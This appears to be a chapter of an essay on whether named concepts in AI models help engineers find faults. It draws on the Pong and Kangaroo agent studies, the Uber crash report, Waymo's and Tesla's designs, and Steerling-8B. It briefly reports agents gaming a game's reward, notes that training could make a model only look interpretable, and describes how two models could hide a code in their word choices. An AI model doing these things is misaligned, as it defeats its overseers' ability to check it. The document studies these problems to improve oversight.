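The tests and proofs described so far check a model against an existing requirement. They can miss serious faults in the requirement itself or in how the parts fit together. The sixth premise is that named concepts help engineers find these faults too.

A part is faulty if it fails its specification. A "triangular" detector that misses triangles is faulty, and an engineer can fix the model by retraining or replacing the detector. A design is faulty if the model can go wrong even when every part meets its specification, as with a road-sign model that has no number concepts.

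| Flaw | Test that would show it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad detector | Compare its scores with labels | The construction symbol goes unnoticed |
| Bad final rule | Give f the true concepts and check its answers | f subtracts two digits when it should add them |
| Missing concept | Look for inputs with the same true concepts but different labels | 30 and 50 signs have identical concept lists |
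| Reliance on the wrong concept | Read f's rule, then change that concept and leave the rest alone | A game-playing agent follows its opponent instead of the ball |
| Faulty exchange between parts over time | Replay a sequence and check what each part receives at each step | A car's software forgets where an object was a moment ago |
| Badly drawn set of concepts | Look for objects that keep changing category, or that people label differently | A person pushing a bicycle |

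When a model gives a wrong answer, an engineer can often narrow down the cause in two steps. First, the engineer replaces the concept scores with their true values and runs f again. If the answer becomes right, a detector caused the error. If it stays wrong, the engineer trains a flexible classifier on the true concepts of many examples. If that classifier gets the case right, f has probably learned a bad rule. If it can't, the concept list is probably missing a concept.

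Both steps assume that f uses the scores according to their ordinary meaning, which was not true of the x-ray model trained jointly with a small λ. A detector can also pass its own test by responding to something that merely occurs alongside the concept, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds concept probes often do.

The procedure also can't start without a wrong answer, and a model that relies on the wrong concept may not give one until conditions change.

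### Following the wrong paddle

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents on Pong and eight other Atari games. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward such as the game score. Some of the agents were ordinary deep networks. The others had several bottlenecks in a row:

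1. An object extractor turns recent frames into a list of objects, each with properties such as type, position, previous position, size and colour.
2. A fixed set of written functions computes relations between the objects, such as their distance along one axis, and properties such as speed.
3. An action selector chooses a move from these relations. The researchers first train it as a small neural network and then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow.

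In the skiing game, for example, the tree steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. With human guidance about which concepts to use, and extra rewards in some games, the concept agents did at least as well as the deep agents on all nine games and slightly better on five.

The tree for Pong showed that, without guidance, the agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable signal.

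Importance maps, also called saliency maps, had not revealed this. For the deep agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a competent player. But the maps don't show how an agent uses each object, so an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to guess where the ball is can still produce a sensible-looking map.

Delfosse and colleagues tested their suspicion with two altered versions of the game, one in which the opponent is invisible but still plays, and one in which it stops moving after it returns the ball. When they hid the opponent, both the deep agents and the unguided concept agents dropped to the level of random play, although the ball was still visible. Deep agents trained with a different algorithm had similar drops, so the shortcut was not unique to the bottleneck design.

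The researchers repaired the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects that the agent could use. The resulting agents played well in both the original game and the version with a hidden opponent. They won by returning steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach.

This is good evidence for the sixth premise because scores on the ordinary game did not reveal the flaw. A tester could have hidden the opponent from a deep agent without using any concepts, but would have needed a reason to try it, which the decision tree provided.

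The study provides much less evidence about faulty detectors, because the researchers assumed that object detection worked. Their extractor read the objects from the game's memory almost perfectly. In a separate test, they dropped 5 per cent of detections and added random position errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents that kept the neural network as their action selector learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. Finding a bad detector in a real system would require the labelled tests from the first premise.

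Kangaroo also had a different kind of fault. The mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Both deep agents and unguided concept agents scored highly this way and never finished the level. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance between mother and joey, and the agents then finished the level. Named concepts made this repair easy to write, but they were hardly needed to find the fault, which anyone watching the game could have seen.

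### Do people find faults this way?

The researchers who inspected the Pong agent had also designed it. Experiments can test whether people who did not design a model can inspect it too, and *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) reports an early one. Its method converts a finished network into a bottleneck by scoring each concept with a probe or with CLIP and fitting a linear f to the scores.

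In one study, researchers built nine models, each with a planted fault. For one model, every training picture of a keyboard also contained a cat, while the test pictures had no cats. Thirty volunteers, all machine-learning researchers or practitioners, saw the ten concepts that counted most towards the affected class and chose which to delete. They took an average of 34 seconds per model. Their deletions raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0 to 71.9 per cent, whereas deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4. Deletions chosen by a program with access to the test data raised it to 74.0 per cent, and retraining on images like those in the test raised it to 82.4.

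Each of the 30 volunteers improved the models on average, though only eight improved all nine. The result shows that people can quickly recognise a concept that doesn't belong. But every model had a fault, and the volunteers chose which concepts to delete from a list of ten. An engineer with 4,000 concepts and no reason to suspect any of them has a harder job.

A side channel, which is an extra path from the network's features to the answer, can weaken such repairs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built models with and without one. When the researchers themselves deleted a concept known to cause errors and rescaled the remaining weights, accuracy rose by about 9 points without the side channel and about 6 with it. They suspect that the side channel still carried information about the deleted concept. In the volunteer study, however, the two kinds of model gained almost equally.

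Deleting a concept can also make a model worse. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to mark unwanted concepts in models that sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds. In the training photographs, the background usually matches the type of bird. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. PIP-Net is a model whose concepts are typical patches from the training images.

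| Treatment | Post-hoc bottleneck | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 71.9 |
| Marked concepts removed | 13.9 | 74.4 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 72.5 |
| Removed, then targeted retraining | 51.9 | 79.4 |

The post-hoc bottleneck had only 10 to 30 concepts. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that it had relied so heavily on background concepts that it had little else to use once they were gone. Ordinary retraining on the same photographs then brought in new background concepts, such as "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

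Their targeted retraining uses the marked concepts to find the photographs that teach the shortcut. It scores each photograph on those concepts, then trains a classifier to distinguish the real pairings of scores and bird labels from randomly shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a pairing a probability η of being shuffled, the photograph gets the training weight

u = η / (1 − η).

A waterbird by the sea is typical of the real data, so it might have an η of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25, while a waterbird in a forest might have an η of 0.8 and a weight of 4. The method also adds unwanted backgrounds to some typical photographs. The post-hoc bottleneck's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions.

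Other studies test whether concepts help people catch individual mistakes. The largest, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), had 705 participants. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the other sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each participant judged ten items, two of which the model got wrong. The table gives the participants' accuracy in per cent.

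| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Its answer | 81 | 79 |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Its answer and six concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

Showing the concepts helped with the emails that the model got wrong, where 68 per cent of judgements were right with the concepts shown, compared with 55 per cent with the answer alone. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

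Participants who could change the concepts corrected only 33 per cent of the wrong ones for sparrows and 22 per cent for emails. About a third of these participants never changed anything. Without them, accuracy on sparrows was 86 per cent, significantly better than with the answer alone, but people who used the controls may have been more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues note that excluding participants who changed nothing made no difference for emails.

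In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied 12 people with expertise in dermatology and 104 lay people playing blackjack. Lay people who changed concepts agreed with the model more often, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. In most cases their corrections made the concept list more accurate without improving the model's answer. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and the model give the concepts different weight. This mismatch could help an engineer find a bad final rule, though the person might be the one who is wrong.

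Fixing a fault doesn't prove that anyone has understood it. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), participants corrected a model by turning its internal components up or down. All of them fixed both of its faults, so the study can't show which tools help most. After four attempts, one participant corrected an error caused by misleading text in an image, without having identified the problem or the component responsible.

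There is therefore little direct evidence on the sixth premise. None of these experiments hid the same fault in both a bottleneck network and an ordinary one, gave each to a different group, and compared how many people in each group found it.

### The Uber crash

Self-driving cars offer evidence on a much larger scale, because developers have often built their software from named parts. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, outside a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

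The software detected objects, labelled each one "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other", predicted its path and planned the car's movements around it. Because the system recorded the labels and predicted paths separately, investigators could follow both up to the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
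| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and at 44 mph it needed only 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. That left one position, and working out a direction of travel takes at least two. The software then treated the object as stationary or, if the label was one such as "vehicle", predicted that it would do what vehicles in that lane usually do.

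The software also had no provision for jaywalkers. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that someone would cross there only if it continuously labelled the person a pedestrian and measured their movement. It never labelled this woman a pedestrian. The set of labels may have contributed, since neither "pedestrian" nor "bicycle" fully describes a person pushing a bicycle.

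The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, and by then avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had designed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid braking for false alarms. After that second, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because it did not use its maximum braking just to soften a crash, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

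Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for jaywalkers. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This result supports the diagnosis, although the new version included other changes.

Road testing had not revealed the fault that the records made clear. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. But the operators were there to take over in an emergency, so a safe trip didn't show that the software could handle such crossings. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. Even if all 50,000 trips had been fair tests,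 the absence of such a crash would have ruled out only rates above about one in 17,000 trips, by the rule of three.

Separate records made the fault findable before the crash, but only if someone looked for it. Uber could have searched the recordings for objects whose label kept changing. It could also have reviewed the rule that ignored jaywalkers, since it was already training its operators to expect them. The NTSB found that Uber lacked adequate procedures for assessing such risks.

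### When every part does its job

Nancy Leveson, a systems-safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that accidents in complex systems often happen without any part failing. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as touchdown and shut down the engines too early. In that case, the legs and the software both met their specifications, so more testing of either part alone would not have revealed the conflict.

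Her argument is a serious objection to testing a model concept by concept, and the Uber crash illustrates it. The car reported no sensor or system failure. Uber delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms and relied on the operator to step in. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one, after a new tablet simplified the second person's note-taking. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Each decision had a reason, but together they made preventing the crash depend on one operator, who was looking at her phone.

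The software mislabeled the pedestrian, so faulty interaction was only part of the failure. But the NTSB treats such mistakes as expected in a system under development, and the rest of the design should have tolerated them.

Named parts also let engineers write requirements for how the parts interact. For example, engineers could require that changing an object's label never erases its position history. To test this, they could replay recorded drives, switch the labels at random, and check whether the software kept a record of how each object had been moving. This test would have exposed the fault in Uber's software without endangering anyone. The assume-guarantee analysis of the taxiing aircraft goes further by working backward from the accident to determine which sequences of wrong estimates the controller can tolerate. This is close to Leveson's advice to start from the hazards of the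 whole system and derive the limits on each part.

This reply covers only interactions between the named parts. Concept scores don't record how many people are in the car, whether the operator is paying attention, or which of Volvo's safety systems are switched on. Volvo's simulations suggest that its own braking system, if switched on, would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

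### Structured and end-to-end driving

Some developers have since given up named parts almost entirely in favor of end-to-end systems, in which a single network learns to turn sensor data directly into driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how the British company Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task. Wayve argues that this network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Tesla also replaced its old code with an end-to-end design.

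Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, concedes the sixth premise. He says that Tesla used to prefer explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but that writing human values into code proved very hard. A driver constantly makes small trade-offs, such as how sharply to brake to give a cyclist more room, and few people could state the rule they follow. He is objecting to the fourth premise, that named concepts can express what the task requires without unacceptable drawbacks.

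Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but also produces named outputs. The model's parts exchange embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers without names, and training adjusts all the parts together. The named outputs include objects, their attributes and a map of the road's structure. Waymo uses these to check planned movements on the road, run simulations and give feedback during training.

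The embeddings form a large side channel around the named outputs, so the named outputs are not a bottleneck. An engineer who finds a pedestrian missing from the object list has found a fault in perception. But if the pedestrian is on the list and the car still drives badly, the engineer can't tell from the list alone whether the planner used that entry or relied on something in the embeddings.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against both splitting a driving system into many modules and making it purely end-to-end. The company says that the industry's early systems, with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, became "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain. Ten modules have 45 possible pairings, compared with three for three modules, and each pairing could hide the kind of conflict that Leveson describes. Waymo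 therefore uses fewer, larger models. It also rejects pure end-to-end systems as black boxes, and its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

Waymo's main safeguard is a separate validation layer, which checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can overrule the driving model. Such a layer can reject a dangerous path without an explanation of why the model chose it, so developers of end-to-end models could add one too. It still needs reliable information about what is on the road. Waymo calls the layer independent, but according to the 2025 account, the component that generates the car's paths also produces signals for validating them. If the shared perception system missed a pedestrian, both the path and the check could be wrong.

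Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. This result covers the whole service, including its lidar, radar, detailed maps and simulations, so it doesn't measure how much the named outputs contribute. To test the sixth premise, developers would have to report how many faults they found by inspecting those outputs before the faults caused trouble on the road, and how many they found only afterwards.

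## Language models with built-in concept layers

Developers have had to loosen the bottleneck to make it work for open-ended text, because nobody can list in advance everything that decides the next word. The designers of a road-sign model could list the concepts that separate its 43 possible answers, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, on any subject. How much an engineer can still verify depends on how the developers loosened the bottleneck.

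### From sorting texts to writing them

Sorting texts into categories is the easier task because the answers again form a short list. One early text bottleneck needed several GPT-4 queries per text, which limited it to about 250 texts from each dataset. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids those queries and works on datasets of more than 500,000 texts.

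These models generate text, and a few named topics can't determine the next word, so the models have a second path to the output that isn't divided into named concepts. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that adversarial training removes information about the named concepts from this path. If that works, an engineer who switches off "sport" doesn't have to worry that the second path still carries it. But that path can still carry grammar, facts and the choice between "is" and "is not", so the engineer can control what the text is about but not what it claims.

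*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) starts from a pretrained language model and attaches small modules to several of its layers. Each module turns a layer's activations into a short list of concept scores, and the final predictor bases its output on these scores. The concepts have no labels during training. Afterwards, a language model proposes a name for each one, based on the phrases and example texts associated with it.

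Ranjbar and colleagues test whether the predictor uses the concepts by deleting those that most support an answer and comparing the effect with that of deleting the same number at random. They point out that a larger effect shows that the predictor relies on those concepts, but doesn't show that each has a clean meaning. The concept model was about as accurate as an ordinary model at classifying toxic comments, but less accurate at classifying fine-grained emotions. A version without concepts was also better at ranking words from the full vocabulary to fill in a missing verb. The concept layer may therefore hurt performance more as the number of possible answers grows, though three tasks on different models aren't enough to establish this.

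### A library of 33,732 concepts

The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills them in any order, and then moves on to the next block, whereas most language models write from left to right.

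Existing concept lists were too narrow to train such a model. The one that Sun and colleagues used for news articles, for example, had categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Guide Labs therefore built its own list with an automated system called Atlas:

1. Atlas splits 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them about a paragraph long. Mistral-Small, an open language model, gives each chunk free-form tags for its subject, purpose and tone. This produces 14 million different tags.
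2. Atlas groups tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and discards about 17,000 that don't hang together.
3. Mistral-Small writes a short label and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, and Atlas merges near-duplicates.
4. A smaller model, the annotator, learns to assign the concepts to new text and labels all 11 billion chunks of the training data.

The final list has 33,732 entries. About 33,600 are subjects, 80 are tones, 38 are references to demographic groups, and only 8 are categories relevant to AI alignment.

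The labels are noisy. Mistral-Small rated the annotator's choices on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a 2 as a success, but the rating instructions define it as a minimal connection or a surface-level mention. Mistral-Small also generated the original tags and the concept names, but its ratings don't seem to be inflated, since people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher on small samples of tags and concepts.

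In a human study, nine people saw the most characteristic words for each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of their responses and called the words incoherent in 17 per cent. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. The Atlas names therefore fit the words, but the study didn't test whether any model can detect the concepts in a text.

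### Splitting one word's score

Just before its output, an ordinary language model has a hidden state h for each position in the text. In Steerling-8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. The score for a token y is h · W_y, where W_y is the token's own list of weights. Steerling-8B splits the hidden state into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

A small network takes h as input and gives each of the 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept has a learned vector, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors weighted by their activations. The model computes û the same way from 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which have no labels in training. The residual ε is what remains of h.

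Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, h = (1, 1), and the token "goal" has weights (2, 1). Its score is 2 + 1 = 3. The table shows one way the score could split.

| Part | Activation | Vector | Activation × vector | Share of the score for "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "football" | 0.8 | (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
| Known concept "cooking" | 0.1 | (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.1 |
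| A discovered concept | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.5 |
| Residual | – | – | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Total | | | (1, 1) | 3.0 |

The shares are exact because the last step only multiplies and adds. If an engineer sets "football" to zero and leaves the other rows unchanged, the score falls from 3 to exactly 1.

But the split would be just as exact if the concepts meant nothing. If we replace the "football" row with an arbitrary vector (0, 1) and an activation of 0.9, its share becomes 0.9, the residual's share grows to 1.7, and the total is still 3. The residual always makes up the difference, so the three parts add up to the original hidden state whatever the concepts are. For the same reason, an engineer could remove the whole concept layer from the finished model without changing its output.

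Guide Labs' earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. It passed only k̂ + û to the output, so every prediction had to go through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in smaller models. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, was about 0.36 with the residual and 0.31 without it. They kept the residual, so Steerling-8B is not a strict bottleneck.

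Training discourages the model from relying on the residual by randomly dropping parts of it and by fitting the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the known concepts leave out. A separate penalty discourages overlap between the known and discovered concepts.

The known concepts learn from the annotator's labels, which show that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not where. Training therefore combines the activations k_t at the chunk's hidden positions into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

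1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. To limit leakage, the model at first receives the labelled concepts instead of its own predictions. It relies entirely on its own predictions by the end of the second training stage, when it also starts to use at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts per token.

### Guide Labs' results

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) gives an area under the ROC curve of 96.2 per cent for detecting known concepts in new text. This is less impressive than it sounds because the list of concepts is so long. If the figure describes how the model ranks concepts within one text, and eight concepts are present, about 1,280 concepts counted as absent would on average score higher than a present one. Some of those may be present but unlabelled, since Atlas never confirms that a concept is absent.

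The company also found that over 84 per cent of each token's score comes from the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues later measured 88 per cent, rising to 89 per cent after training the model to follow instructions. This measure counts known and discovered concepts together. It also treats each token's score separately, while the model's choice of token depends on the differences between scores. Suppose a sentence about a drug could continue with "safe" or "dangerous", and the medical concepts add 5 points to both. If the residual adds 0.5 to "safe" and 0.9 to "dangerous", the concepts account for 91 and 85 per cent of the two scores, but "dangerous" scores higher only because of the residual.

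Removing the residual from the finished model is a better test. Guide Labs found that this had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks, so an engineer could run the model as a true bottleneck on those tasks. The concepts may still not be meaningful, because the known concepts outnumber the values in the hidden state by eight to one, and image models with that many concepts can work well even when the concepts are random words. The limit of 160 active concepts per token makes it harder for random concepts to work well. Training a model on shuffled concept labels would show how much of its performance depends on their meaning.

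Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, to measure how much the layer worsens performance. They conclude that it does so by a small amount that stays the same at every scale. Their smallest models make this hard to judge, because the concept layer held about 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, compared with about 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. They acknowledge that this probably makes the models with concepts appear to improve faster than they do. Still, a curve fitted to the small models predicted the large one's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against an actual 2.72.

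All four interpretability measures also improved with scale, but some of the values are hard to interpret. For example, the error in detecting concepts, averaged over the full list of concepts, was 0.002. If a chunk has about eight labels, a detector that gave every concept the same low probability regardless of the text would also score about 0.002.

The table gives average benchmark scores, in per cent, for Steerling-8B and other open models of similar size. The two columns use different sets of benchmarks.

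| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as within about 10 per cent of the other models' average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That is fair for the first column, but in the second Steerling-8B is about 26 per cent below the average. Differences in data and training could explain much of either gap. Isolating the concept layer's effect would require an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without it. The other models date from 2023 to 2025, so the comparison can't show how much such a layer would reduce a leading model's performance today.

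### How much an engineer can test

Each known concept has a label, a description and a set of typical words, so an engineer can write a test for "state elections" much as they would for "triangular". By the rule of three, testing all the known concepts would take about 10 million labels. Testing only the 500 that matter most for a particular use would take 150,000, which is feasible.

The other three-quarters of the concepts have no specification. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains that, once training is finished, the company names these concepts based on the tokens they make most likely. Some are easy to recognise, such as British spellings or the word "you" in six languages. On the company's measure of coherence, the discovered concepts typically scored 0.20 to 0.30 and the known ones 0.35 to 0.45. The tokens also show only how a concept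 affects the output, while testing a concept as a detector requires knowing which texts should activate it.

A single 32-layer transformer with about 96 per cent of the parameters computes the hidden state, and small networks read all 135,000 concept activations from it, so a known concept can't be tested as a separate part. Errors in different concepts can occur together, and retraining the transformer to fix one concept can change the others. The model also does its reasoning in those 32 layers. When it solves an equation, the concept layer might show "algebra" next to the answer, but not the steps.

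Concepts can still leak information that their labels don't cover, because the activations are soft scores. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's share of the output would still be exact, but its label would be incomplete. Their overlap penalty doesn't address this, since it compares the known concepts as a group with the discovered ones. That overlap also nearly doubled during instruction training, from 1.5 to 2.9.

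The last step allows some simple proofs. An activation can't exceed 1, so in the worked example "football" can't add more than 2.5 to the score for "goal", whatever the input. But safety requirements usually concern a whole answer, and errors add up over its length. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of an undetected violation, the union bound on the chance of at least one in a 500-token answer is 50 per cent. Many requirements, such as accuracy, also don't depend on the topic, so a true sentence about vaccines and a false one can have the same list of concepts.

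Concepts can also interact through the words they share. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing" from the output, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because their weights pointed away from the concept. They fixed this by lowering only the scores of words that the concept makes more likely. Anyone who removes a concept therefore has to test the resulting text as well as the concept's activation.

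Steerling-8B's development also gives a little evidence on whether named concepts help people find faults. Madsen and colleagues identified four problems after the main training run. They found two of them, a loss of general knowledge and weak mathematics and coding, using ordinary benchmarks. They found the other two using the concept measures and steering tests, but both were faults in the concept layer itself.

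### Can training make a model only look interpretable?

Guide Labs trains Steerling-8B to match concept labels and then presents the concepts as an explanation of its output. A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the more basic objection that this could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. More generally, a good score on an interpretability measure is weaker evidence of interpretability when developers have trained the model to do well on that measure.

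The post has no reply from Guide Labs, but Madsen and colleagues address both parts of the problem in their paper. On causation, they argue that the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output, unlike a probe added afterwards. That argument is incomplete, because the residual can make up for any change in the concepts. The test without the residual is more convincing, because the concept layer must then produce the answer alone.

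They accept that a concept's name can be wrong or incomplete even when the concept affects the output exactly as calculated. Training on labels is supposed to prevent this, and their human study supports the names. But most of their other checks use the annotator's labels or a language model's judgement, so these checks don't provide independent evidence that the model detects what the names describe.

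Steerling-8B has one set of weights for detecting a concept and another for the vector that represents it in the output. To steer the model towards a concept, the researchers added its vector to the hidden state in several layers. After the main training run, about a third of the tested concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the vector. An engineer therefore has to check both what activates a concept and how the concept affects the text.

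Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to activate a concept when they added its vector and to produce words associated with it. They compared two short training runs that differed only in this step. The run with the step scored slightly higher for how clearly the concept appeared in the text (1.24 out of 2, compared with 1.21) and improved more on text quality (1.14, compared with 0.99). At the end of the full second training stage, the model's combined score was 1.148, about the same as the 1.156 they had achieved earlier by describing the concept in the prompt. The training made the model easier to control, but it also made steering weaker evidence of a concept's meaning, because the model had been trained to pass that kind of test.

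### Fewer connections instead of named concepts

A concept layer leaves most of the network unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI tried to simplify the network itself. They trained language models with most weights fixed at zero, so each unit has few connections. For a given task, they then removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, and called what remained a circuit.

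On simple test tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit sharply reduced performance, so the model did depend on it. The researchers also trained linear maps, called bridges, between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one, which might help others use the sparse model to study the ordinary one.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights and explains a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones individually, far more than in ordinary models. One difficulty is that a weight can belong to several circuits and do something different in each.

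This approach deals with the part of the model that Steerling-8B leaves undivided. A short, known mechanism could also allow shorter proofs, as it did for the small networks that find the largest number in a list. But the circuits don't come with names or specifications, so someone has to work out what each one does before writing a requirement for it. The evidence so far comes from simple tasks.

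### Tools for finished models

Most leading models have neither a concept layer nor sparse weights, so researchers have to study them after training, often with sparse autoencoders. Madsen and colleagues argue against relying on these, citing a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders trained from different random starts found different features. Random autoencoders in that study also did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. A built-in concept list avoids the first problem because the known concepts are the same in every training run, though the detector for a concept may still learn something different each time.

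A newer method describes a model's internal activity in ordinary text instead of using a list of concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together at Anthropic, one to write the description and the other to reconstruct the activity from it. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. When AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than those using the comparison methods, and they could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

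Free text suits open-ended output better than a fixed list because a description can mention something nobody thought to include. But it is harder to test, because an engineer can set a pass threshold for a concept like "state elections", while a paragraph about a model's internal activity has no fixed set of correct answers. Leakage could occur here too. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the two models could in principle use particular word choices as a code, and a description could then help the reconstruction without being true. The description also plays no part in producing the output, so correcting it doesn't change the model's behavior.

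At least one interpretability team has nevertheless moved towards methods it can use soon. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the team's shift to tasks that test whether a method helps with safety problems in today's models. One influence on the speaker was a study by Anthropic's interpretability team of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's evaluation awareness, its ability to recognise that it is being tested.
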